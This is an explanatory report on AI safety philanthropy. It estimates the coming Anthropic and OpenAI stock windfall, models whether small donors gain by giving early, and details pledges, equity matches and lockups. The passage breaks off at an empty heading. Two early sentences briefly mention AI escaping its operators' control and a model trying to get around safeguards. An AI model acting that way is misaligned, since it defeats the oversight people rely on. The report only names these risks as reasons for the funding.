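# Giving to AI Safety Before Anthropic and OpenAI Stock Wealth Reaches Charities

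## What is the expected windfall, and who pays for AI safety work without it?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT, pay their staff partly in stock, which is now worth a great deal. When Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, the market valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many people who hold stock in these companies intend to give some of it away. "The windfall" means the charitable money that observers expect from Anthropic and OpenAI stock, whether it comes from employees, founders or funds linked to the companies.

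Some of the windfall will probably go to AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophes, for instance by helping someone build a pathogen or by escaping the control of the people who run it. Donors who already support that work out of ordinary incomes therefore have to decide whether, if far more money is coming, they should give before it reaches charities, even if that means bringing forward gifts they had planned for later years.

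Nobody knows how big the windfall will be. The most widely quoted estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who in May 2026 put the new philanthropic assets at about $370 billion (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank on global poverty, gives a higher range of $50 billion to $100 billion a year. These figures cover every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and they change with share prices. One of the largest pieces, the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their equity, is also voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

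### Who pays now

Much of AI safety nonprofits' work is research. METR tests how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Redwood Research designs safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them, and Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and trends in AI models. Other groups train people. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), BlueDot Impact has taught courses to more than 4,500 students and professionals, and MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Think tanks such as RAND study how to control AI chips and how to stop thieves from copying a trained model.

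Little AI safety work has paying customers. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Berger can be expected to hold this view because he runs the field's largest funder, but Redwood is a fair example. It received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach.

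Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds and vets grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In December 2024 Benjamin Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for another funder, estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and often 80% of a single organisation's funding (Todd (2024), *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*). These are an insider's rough, unaudited estimates, though Coefficient itself acknowledged in October 2025 that it and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of the funding.

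Manifund, a platform that raises money for safety projects, has compiled newer totals in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin, last updated on 1 November, lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
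| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders together | about 17 | about 53 |
| Sum of the rows | about 566 | about 1,850 |

On these numbers, philanthropic funding will more than triple in a year, and Coefficient's share will fall from about 72% to about 54%. Both results are rough, because many of the entries are best guesses and some dollars appear twice when funders give through one another. Coefficient's row also slightly understates Moskovitz's own share, because he is putting $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn.

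The OpenAI Foundation's row matters more for who pays without the windfall. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its money is already part of the windfall. Its $250 million is also an estimate, because by 1 November it had not published a list of the AI grants it had described in June. Without that row, the 2026 total is about $1.6 billion, and Coefficient supplies 62% of it. The field therefore still has one dominant funder, though that funder has become much bigger.

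Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and the training of new people, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 comes from adding up two of Coefficient's grant lists. By comparison, Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025.

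A commitment can cover several years of spending. Redwood's latest grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI covers three. The nonprofits will spend far less than $1.85 billion in 2026, though no source gives a reliable figure.

Even so, the field is small compared with the expected windfall and with other areas of philanthropy. Coefficient estimated in 2025 that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about twenty times as large as AI safety philanthropy. Those climate figures are five to eight times as large as the 2026 forecasts for AI safety. The field's $1.85 billion is about 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, so if 5% of the windfall went to AI safety, the field's income would roughly double, provided that existing funders did not give less in response, which economists call crowding out, or displacement.

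AI safety work still has funding gaps, even with a dominant funder that has a billion dollars to give. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, gave several reasons in a discussion with readers. Some organisations want a wider mix of donors and find money from other sources scarcer than Coefficient's. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Others are waiting because Coefficient is short of grantmaking capacity, the number of people able to find and judge projects (Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, was recruiting at the time). Good Ventures also chooses not to fund some kinds of work. In 2024 Todd listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could have experiences, and high school outreach, and guessed that groups in such categories had access to only about a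 quarter of the available philanthropic money.

Some nonprofits have secured money from several funders. The research group FAR.AI announced commitments of more than $30 million during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient.

### From a stock grant to a charity's bank account

The windfall is further away than headlines about pledges suggest. The path of one share belonging to a hypothetical engineer who joins Anthropic in early 2024 shows why.

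A share promised to an employee becomes hers only when it vests, after she has worked at the company long enough. If she leaves before then, she forfeits it. An Anthropic employee named Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after four months, told Axios that staff must stay six months before any stock vests, so he left with none (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

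Our engineer stays, and by 2025 the share has vested, but she still can't easily sell it. Anthropic is private at this point, so its stock isn't traded on an exchange, and private companies commonly restrict whom their shareholders may sell to. Her opportunity is a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which holders may sell a limited number of shares. Anthropic opened one in February 2026 for up to $6 billion of stock held by current and former employees, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). OpenAI holds one "every year or two", according to a stockholder who commented on Todd's post. Between these sales, an employee can be a millionaire on paper with nothing to donate. *What do we know about AI company employee giving?* (2026) recommends borrowing against the stock, but a commenter there replied that OpenAI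 forbids its employees to do so.

Suppose she sells a few shares in February and keeps this one. In November Anthropic lists on the stock market, and the share has a public price, say $100. She is then subject to a lockup, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell their shares and often may not give them away either. Pollard found that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. She can promise the $100 to charity during the lockup, but no charity can spend it yet.

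When the lockup ends, she transfers the share to a donor-advised fund (DAF), a charitable account. She gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants from the account later. By giving the share without selling it first, she usually also avoids tax on its rise in value. Anthropic may add shares of its own through its equity match programme, up to three for each one she gives if she has the most generous terms. The DAF sells her share and holds $100 in cash.

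The money may then stay in the DAF, which has no deadline for paying out. If she takes two years to choose a recipient, the same $100 will appear in news stories in 2026 and on her tax return for 2027, but a nonprofit won't be able to hire anyone with it until 2029.

Her choice of account also limits whom she can support. US law divides nonprofits into types named after sections of the tax code. Gifts to a 501(c)(3), the ordinary kind of charity, are tax-deductible, but the organisation may lobby only a little. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. In practice, money in a DAF goes to 501(c)(3)s. To support a 501(c)(4), our engineer would have to sell the share herself, pay tax on the gain and give what was left. If the tax came to $30, her $100 share would become a $70 gift. One reader of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* (2025) regretted putting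 a good part of their wealth into a DAF, having decided within a year that the best opportunities lay outside 501(c)(3)s.

### Two kinds of donor

Arguments for giving early predate Anthropic's listing. In December 2024 Todd suggested that other donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which made giving immediately look attractive, and a reader responded by selling $200,000 more OpenAI stock than planned. The following year *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, published on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates, urged holders of stock in the leading AI companies to consider selling and donating most of what they meant to give. On 3 December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, considered the question for ordinary donors in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman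 2025). He was thinking of using savings to give more that year because he expected money to do more good before the new donors arrived. By March 2026 the discussion had spread widely enough for Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient, to report on it. The event under discussion remained hypothetical until Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave it a date.

Kaufman and the LessWrong post both predict that far more money will arrive later, but they address different groups, which give up very different things by acting early.

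A stockholder who sells gives up whatever the stock would have earned. One commenter on the LessWrong post illustrated the tradeoff with invented numbers. If $1 for your favourite project today is worth as much to you as $1.70 for it in a year, you should hold the stock only if you expect it to return more than 70%. The threshold drops to 40% if you allow for the chance of finding a better project by then. Anthropic's stock easily exceeded both thresholds. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion in November, nearly four times as much, although new shares issued in between would make the gain on each old share somewhat smaller. An employee who sold in the February tender offer in order to donate therefore gave up a large gain. Few people could have counted on that increase, and it is weak evidence about the next nine months.

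From here on, this report considers only small donors, individuals whose gifts are too small to change a large funder's overall plans. A small donor typically has ordinary savings and no Anthropic stock, and she earns perhaps a few percent a year by waiting. She can't change the size of the windfall or when it arrives. She needs to know the marginal value of her gift, which is the good done by one more dollar on top of what others already give, and how far that value will fall once the new money arrives. If it falls by more than her savings would have grown, she does better to give early.

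## Why might a gift made before the money arrives do more good?

Kaufman argues for giving while a charity's budget is still small. He imagines that other people will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he splits it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The plans differ only in when $100,000 arrives. That sum would add about 9% to this year's budget but only about 1% to next year's, so he expects it to do more good now.

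The numbers are invented, but Kaufman regrets missing a similar opportunity to give more to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, before Open Philanthropy began funding it. When he wrote in December 2025, he was using a prediction market forecast that put the median date for Anthropic's listing at June 2027. Anthropic listed about seven months earlier than that.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, made much the same choice before Anthropic existed. In GiveWell's *Front-loading my personal giving this year* (2016), he planned to give two years' worth of donations at once and nothing in 2017. Expected tax changes first prompted the idea, but he also hoped that Open Philanthropy would attract more donors, who might fund the projects he had in mind. He concluded that "giving opportunities may get weaker, but are unlikely to get stronger".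 He would not have given more than three years' worth at once, because he thought too much could change in that time.

### A model with two years

The percentages in Kaufman's example matter only if a charity does less good with each extra dollar as its budget grows. If every dollar did the same amount of good, $100,000 would do as much good in a $10 million year as in a $1 million year. A reader of his post asked how close to logarithmic the value of these charities is, and a small model shows why the answer matters.

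Suppose a charity receives F1 dollars this year and F2 dollars next year. Let f(F) be the good it does in a year with F dollars, so over both years it does f(F1) + f(F2). The marginal value of a dollar, f'(F), is the slope of f when the charity already has F dollars.

A donor who gives a dollar now adds f'(F1). If she keeps the dollar for a year and earns a return of r on it, she can give 1 + r dollars, which add (1 + r)f'(F2). Giving now is therefore better when

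f'(F1) > (1 + r) f'(F2).

If a donor's savings earn 4%, a dollar she gives this year has to do just over 4% more good than a dollar she gives next year for giving now to be the better choice. The model counts good done in either year equally and assumes she knows how much money is coming.

Now suppose that value is logarithmic, so f(F) is the natural logarithm of F. Each doubling of the budget then adds the same amount of good, and marginal value is 1/F, which means that a dollar does half as much good once the budget has doubled. Measured in millions of dollars, Kaufman's options compare as follows, if savings earn nothing:

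- Giving all $200,000 now yields ln(1.2) + ln(10) = 2.485.
- Splitting it yields ln(1.1) + ln(10.1) = 2.408.
- Keeping it all until next year yields ln(1) + ln(10.2) = 2.322.

These totals are close because most of the good comes from other people's $11 million, which would yield 2.303 on its own. The donor's gift adds 0.182 if she gives everything now, 0.105 if she splits it and 0.020 if she waits. By this measure, her gift does about nine times as much good this year as it would next year.

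After the $200,000 gift, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year, so a further dollar still does 10/1.2, or about 8.3, times as much good now as it would next year. A saved dollar would have to grow more than eightfold in a year to justify waiting.

The threshold is much lower if returns diminish more slowly. Suppose marginal value falls with the square root of funding, so that doubling a budget cuts the value of the next dollar by 29% instead of 50%. The ratio after the gift is then the square root of 8.3, or about 2.9. Ordinary savings will not triple in a year either, but Anthropic's stock nearly tripled or did better in the nine months to November 2026. Under this assumption, a person with a savings account could be right to give now and a stockholder could be right to wait.

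The table shows the good a dollar does if given this year, divided by the good it would do if saved for a year at 4% and then given. In the last column, marginal value falls with the fourth root of funding, so doubling funding cuts it by only 16%.

| Growth in funding by next year | Logarithmic | Square root | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
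| Doubling | 1.92 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Tenfold | 9.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Funding doesn't have to grow nearly tenfold for a small donor to do more good by giving early. With logarithmic value, it only has to grow faster than her savings. With the square root it has to grow by a little over 8%, and with the fourth root by about 17%. The shape of the curve mostly affects how much she gains, and she gains very little if the curve is flat and funding grows modestly.

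Nobody has measured how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as AI safety funding grows. Two writers on forums where donors discuss these questions guessed that doubling the money would roughly halve the value of the next dollar, as a logarithmic curve implies. One of them argued that later money goes to weaker people and organisations, and that even if everyone were equally able, the first hundred researchers would take the most important problems and leave lesser ones for the thousandth. Both reasons are sensible, but "half" is still a guess, and logarithmic value is such a common assumption among these donors that the two writers' agreement is not much evidence.

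Coefficient's experience suggests a flatter curve. Berger reports that its technical AI safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. If value were logarithmic and nothing else had changed, the last dollar in 2025 would have done about 70% less good than the last dollar in 2024. Yet one of Coefficient's grantmakers thought that the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same while the team tripled in size. This is a funder's impression of its own grants, and it covers all of them, whereas a small donor needs to know about the last dollar. Even so, the grantmaker would probably have noticed a 70% fall.

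The most likely explanation is that the team, with three times the staff, could find and check more good projects, so the money available for each one may not have risen much. Similarly, Epoch AI's latest grant from Coefficient provides more than two and a half times as much per year as the previous four years of support, but Epoch is also roughly tripling its capacity. In the model, f stays the same from one year to the next. But if a charity can use ten times as much money equally well next year, a budget ten times as large does not reduce the value of a dollar.

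So the benefit of giving early depends on how much money grows relative to the good projects that donors can find. The windfall adds money without adding projects or people to judge them, so Kaufman's conclusion is still plausible. But a donor who compares only two years' funding totals will overstate how much she gains by giving early.

### Waiting with everyone else's stock

The LessWrong post that urged stockholders to sell in 2025 applied the same reasoning to a whole community of donors. Each year, donors can fund the best available projects first. If they save their money and spend it all at once later, some of it has to go to weaker projects, and some of the opportunities they passed over may be gone. The post was openly one-sided because its writers assumed that readers already knew the case for holding their stock.

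It also pointed out that many of these donors hold the same stock while they wait to give. If Anthropic's shares rise, each donor has more to give, but so do all the others.

Growth in the stock that other donors hold can cancel some or all of the benefit of waiting. Suppose that all of next year's donations will come from stock worth F0 today, which grows by a factor of 1 + r. Each dollar one stockholder has in that stock also becomes 1 + r dollars. If value is logarithmic, those dollars do (1 + r) × 1/((1 + r)F0) = 1/F0 of good, whatever the return. A tenfold rise in the share price would give her ten times as much money, but each dollar would do a tenth as much good. With the square-root curve, the same rise would make her gift about 3.2 times as valuable. Stockholders who believe in slowly diminishing returns can therefore still have a reason to hold.

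This disagreement came up again in 2026 over much larger sums. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, discusses why a philanthropist who takes advanced AI seriously might expect investments to grow 10- to 100-fold. It also considers the case for spending most philanthropic money during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Charities could then buy AI labour instead of struggling to hire people.

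A tenfold return would exceed even the eightfold threshold in Kaufman's example if everyone else's giving stayed the same. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that others' giving would grow too, because future donors already own AI stocks. For example, a donor might be able to provide half of all philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion this year. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, and her $10 billion will be about 1% of a trillion-dollar total. If a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the funding, she will lose nearly all of her impact by waiting.

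The example exaggerates the loss. It implies that philanthropic funding this year is $2 billion, which is about the size of AI safety funding alone. The $100 billion a year is the top of the Center for Global Development's range for all causes combined. If 5% of that $100 billion went to AI safety, other donors would be giving $50 billion after the tenfold rise, and her $10 billion would be 17% of the total. Her share would fall to a third of what it was, rather than a fiftieth. She would still have done better to give now, but a donor who assumes a flatter curve, or who is confident that AI labour will make later dollars more productive, could reasonably disagree.

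Forethought describes the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors. One possible reason, based on the model, is that an AI boom would dilute the gift of a small donor with ordinary savings without giving her a share of the growth. If AI stocks rose tenfold while she earned 4%, she would have $1.04 to give for each dollar saved, while the field's other donors would be ten times richer. She can now buy Anthropic shares on the open market, but with logarithmic value that would only protect her against the rise in other donors' stock. Her gift would still be diluted when money that is locked up today becomes available to charities, even if the share price never moves.

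### Why haven't large funders already evened things out?

Another reader of Kaufman's post objected that the opportunity shouldn't exist, because large funders such as Coefficient and GiveWell could also see the Anthropic money coming. Ideally, they would have moved spending from years when a dollar does less good to years when it does more, until little difference remained.

In Kaufman's example, a foundation that controlled all $11 million would bring $4.5 million forward and spend $5.5 million each year. An extra dollar would then do the same good in either year, so a small donor might as well wait and collect the interest. The reader accepted that funders might have misjudged how much Anthropic's employees would give, but thought it would be "a bit surprising" if they had been so wrong that the value of an extra dollar fell significantly between 2025 and 2026.

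AI safety funding is on course to more than triple in 2026, before most Anthropic employees can give the bulk of their stock, so spending has clearly not been smooth. It is harder to say whether an extra dollar now does less good than before, because funders may also have found more good projects.

Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for speeding up its own spending. Its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, which makes urgent work more valuable in any given year. They also expected a wave of new donors and wanted charities to be ready for it. They wrote that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years", since organisations need time to hire and plan. A funder that had already spread its spending so that a dollar did equal good in every year would have no reason to think this. Coefficient has an interest in justifying its faster spending, but it has also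 backed that judgement with hundreds of millions of dollars.

Coefficient didn't move sooner partly because of limited staff time, which it calls the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. A foundation can't usefully bring forward $100 million if nobody is free to investigate the grants. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would use their limited time to start new organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. Yet within months Coefficient was on track to triple its commitments to technical safety, security and training. If the largest funder in the field could not predict its own spending for the year, other donors could hardly have planned around it precisely.

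Coefficient also couldn't forecast the windfall. When Smith asked how large Coefficient might become, Berger replied that it had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. To bring forward the right amount of spending, a funder needs at least a rough idea of how much those individuals will give to AI safety and when.

Good Ventures also had its own timetable. Its founders want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and by the end of 2024 the foundation was approaching the level of spending this required, according to Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. A foundation that sets its pace this way may not be comparing what a dollar for AI safety would do in 2026 with what it would do in 2027. This obstacle has since weakened. In March 2026, Berger described Good Ventures as eager to speed up. Coefficient's other donors,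 who supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, are less flexible because many of them care about particular causes. Coefficient can't use a gift meant for lead poisoning to fill a gap in AI safety funding.

Even the principle behind the objection describes Coefficient less well than it used to. The organisation has long tried to equalise marginal returns, but Berger describes this as comparing its different funds, and doesn't mention comparing one year with the next. He now wants staff to spend less time on such comparisons. Many of Coefficient's best grants were far better than its minimum standard, but only after its staff had recruited a founder or largely built the grantee organisation themselves. Staff have less time to find more of these grants if they spend it trying to equalise marginal returns precisely.

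Some of the gap would remain even if these problems disappeared, because a foundation can bring forward only its own money, not an Anthropic employee's. Suppose that in Kaufman's example a foundation provides $1 million each year and new stockholders provide the other $9 million next year. If the foundation spends both years' money at once, the charity gets $2 million now and $9 million later. If the value of funding is logarithmic, then even after a small donor gives $200,000 now, another dollar would do about four times as much good this year as next year. A foundation as rich as Good Ventures could narrow the gap further by drawing on budgets for later years, so this limit matters most for smaller funders. The charity could also narrow the gap by spending its reserves now, if it trusted the forecast enough to risk being left with nothing.

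Large funders may also earn more by waiting than small donors do. A foundation that expects its investments to gain 50% in a year should stop shifting spending from next year to this year once a dollar does 1.5 times as much good now as it would next year. At that point the foundation gains nothing by spending sooner, but a small donor whose savings earn 4% would still do about 44% more good by giving now than by waiting a year.

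The objection is nonetheless stronger now than when the reader made it. One forum writer predicted before the listing that AI safety giving would reach about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's stock could be sold, or perhaps sooner if other funders planned for it. Funding has nearly reached that level already. A gift in December 2026 adds to a budget more than three times as large as when Kaufman was writing, and the increase still to come may be proportionally smaller. If funding doubles again next year, a small donor does 92% more good by giving now, according to the logarithmic column of the table. If large funders have already brought forward so much of their giving that funding grows by only 25%, she does 20% more good, or hardly any more with a flatter curve.

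### Is the field short of money at all?

Other critics doubt that more money would help much in either year. One commenter on the 2025 LessWrong post argued that Open Philanthropy could probably have spent ten times as much already. They blamed excessive caution and a failure to expand grantmaking, and saw no particular reason for those problems to go away within a year or two. Coefficient now takes far more risk with its money than it did then, but it still reports having more promising projects than people to work on them.

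However, F1 in the model is the money a charity has actually received, not money still in a foundation's account. If a funder has $10 billion but only enough staff to place $1 billion, a good project it hasn't reached may have no money, and the first dollars that project receives could be very valuable. A small donor who knows the people involved can fund it without using any of the funder's time. She then has to judge the project herself, and the field is short of that skill. If she gives to a well-known organisation that already has as much money as it can use, the critics are right about her gift.

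A shortage of people can also strengthen the case for giving early, depending on when it starts to limit what a charity can spend. If the charity in Kaufman's example can use at most $5 million a year, it can spend everything it gets this year, but half of next year's $10 million will go unspent, and another dollar next year will achieve nothing until the charity has grown. Kaufman thought the work he most wanted to support might become limited by capacity rather than money, because running a biosecurity project had taught him that programmes take time to expand. But if the charity can use only $900,000 this year, it already has all the money it can use, and an extra dollar does no immediate good. A donor who expects it to be able to use more later should wait, unless her gift would help it grow.

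Money can also relieve a shortage of people, though donors disagree about how. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to pay more, because they compete with AI companies for staff. One reader of the LessWrong post had given up AI safety work because many nonprofit jobs paid less than $120,000, which wasn't enough to raise children in San Francisco. Another, who makes grants to people new to the field, replied that many competent people would gladly do the work for under $50,000 and can't get even that. This grantmaker had once paid £10,000 for someone to spend six months learning the field, and the recipient later wrote what was then one of the most highly rated posts on a leading forum for alignment research. This is only one success, chosen by the person who funded it. But some small donors could give £10,000 by themselves, while a professional grantmaker with a billion-dollar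 budget would have to spend time on a grant that used very little of it.

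## How much stock is pledged, how firmly, and when can it be given?

Anthropic stock could reach charities from Anthropic's employees, its seven founders, or a fund the company set up in October 2026. Press reports often add some of these amounts together, but a donor who wants to know what could arrive in 2027 has to separate them. The founders have promised the most stock, but their promise is the least firm. The fund has no payout dates. Employees have pledged the least stock, but theirs will probably reach charities first.

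### Employees and the equity match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity match. For employees who joined by 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for each one they give to charity, on up to half of their stock. For later joiners, it adds one share for each one they give, on up to a quarter. Canelakes traces both rates to plan documents that Anthropic filed with its S-1, the registration statement a company submits to US regulators before going public.

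The caps widen the gap between the two groups. Suppose two employees each hold $10 million of stock, and both give as much as Anthropic will match. The early joiner gives $5 million and Anthropic adds $15 million, so charity gets $20 million, twice the value of her stake. The later joiner gives $2.5 million and Anthropic adds $2.5 million, so charity gets $5 million.

These terms give an employee a strong reason to follow through on a pledge. The engineer with the $100 share would owe $30 in tax if she sold it, leaving her $70 to spend. She joined in early 2024, so she gets the 3-to-1 rate. If she gives the share away instead, and it falls within her cap, her DAF ends up with $400. A colleague who joined in 2025 gives up the same $70 and puts $200 into his DAF. The match also gives both of them a reason to hold off donating from their salaries, since a dollar of stock will fund much more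 giving once they can transfer it.

The technology news site TechCrunch estimated on the day of the listing that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matches. It used a price of $95 a share. Neither figure comes from Anthropic, but together they imply how much of the pledged stock belongs to early joiners. Let x be the stock pledged on 3-to-1 terms, in billions of dollars. The rest, 23 − x, gets the 1-to-1 rate, so

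3x + (23 − x) = 53,

which gives x = 15. About 65% of the pledged stock is therefore on the 3-to-1 terms. Allowing for rounding in both of TechCrunch's figures, the share could be anywhere from 62% to 69%. It would be higher if employees had also pledged stock beyond their caps, because that stock earns no match.

With matches included, early joiners account for $60 billion of the $76 billion. The employee part of the windfall therefore depends mostly on people who joined when Anthropic was much smaller, so a survey of its current staff could easily mislead. Pollard puts the workforce at 5,300. If half of them have pledged, the average pledge is nearly $9 million before any match. However, former employees may have pledged some of the stock, and a few early engineers probably raised the average a lot.

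These pledges become gifts only when a DAF receives the stock. In March 2026 a forum writer who advises donors guessed that DAFs owned only about 1% of the stock that staff had set aside for them. That was a quick estimate, based partly on private information, and it is now old. But many staff have had few chances to transfer most of their shares since then, so most of the $23 billion probably still belongs to employees.

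Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares, which have no voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally convert into ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a DAF should still be able to get the normal market price.

### The founders

All seven Anthropic founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. At the offer price of $83, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion. Three weeks before the listing, Sataua valued the same pledge at $79.4 billion because the paper used the share price from Anthropic's last private funding round.

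In the S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which are not legally binding. Backing out would still embarrass a founder, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the promise publicly in an essay in January 2026. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom, which could be charities, private foundations, DAFs or something else. TechCrunch left the founders out of its total for this or a similar reason, and a cautious donor should at least count their pledges separately.

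Founders of technology companies often keep their stock to keep their votes. Anthropic's founders jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Sataua reports that a founder stays in the LLC by keeping just 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the listing, so a founder could give away the other 98% and still help decide how the LLC votes. (A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the power to choose most of the board.) This arrangement removes one reason to delay giving but doesn't otherwise encourage founders to give sooner.

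A founder who wanted to give the full 80% as soon as possible would probably have to wait until autumn 2027, because the founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. It could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its third-quarter 2027 results, and some of the founders' shares become eligible for release at around 180 days.

Founders can give cash before then. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the day after the listing that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children.

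### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has already transferred 846.8 million shares to its Public Benefit Fund. They made up 5% of the company on 30 June on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. At the offer price, they were worth about $70 billion.

The fund that now holds the shares is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and no charity has a claim on the shares. This channel may therefore be no firmer than a personal pledge, even though the shares have already been transferred. Anthropic has announced no timetable for paying anything out, but it has promised more details about governance in the coming months.

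Anthropic chose an LLC because it can move between different kinds of giving more easily than a 501(c)(3) can, according to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might make large donations to ordinary nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, the main example being workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and it keeps its own AI safety research inside the company. It has not said whether the fund will support safety research elsewhere.

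The board may also add 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first trigger at $124.50 a share. By 4 December the stock had risen to about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). A further rise of about 4% would reach the first trigger.

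On the June share count, 2% of Anthropic is about 340 million shares, worth $42 billion at the trigger price. The pledges made by thousands of employees would be worth about $30 billion at that price, so a good week on the stock market could, on paper, add more to the windfall than all of them combined. But the board would decide whether to add the new shares, which would go into the same LLC, again with no dates set.

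### What the pledges are worth

These promises are all of shares, so the dollar totals in the news go out of date within days. Anthropic priced its offering at $83. The stock opened at $111.50 the next morning, closed that day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. The table converts TechCrunch's dollar estimates back into shares and values them at three prices. It assumes the founders still hold all the shares Sataua counted. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

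| | Shares (millions) | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (23 November) | At about $120 (4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee pledges | 242 | 20 | 21 | 29 |
| Anthropic's match | 558 | 46 | 49 | 67 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 74 | 102 |
| Total without founders | 1,647 | 137 | 144 | 198 |
| Founders' pledges | 1,352 | 112 | 118 | 162 |
| Total | 2,999 | 249 | 263 | 360 |

TechCrunch's total, which leaves out the founders, was $156 billion at $95 a share. With the founders included, the total rose by almost $100 billion in the eleven days to 4 December. That increase is more than fifty times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026, and it could be lost just as quickly. Anthropic's pledges alone are now worth nearly as much on paper as the $370 billion in new philanthropic assets that Ransohoff estimated in May.

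Nobody could sell 3 billion shares at $120, because the whole offering, including the extra shares the underwriting banks bought, came to 1.127 billion. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a column by the fund manager Michael Kramer, argues that the stock could drift lower as insiders become free to sell. DAFs would add to the selling as they turned donated shares into cash. They could soften the effect by spreading their sales over years, but the money would then arrive more slowly.

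If Anthropic has to issue all 558 million matching shares, other stockholders' stakes in the company will shrink by about 4%.

### When the shares can move

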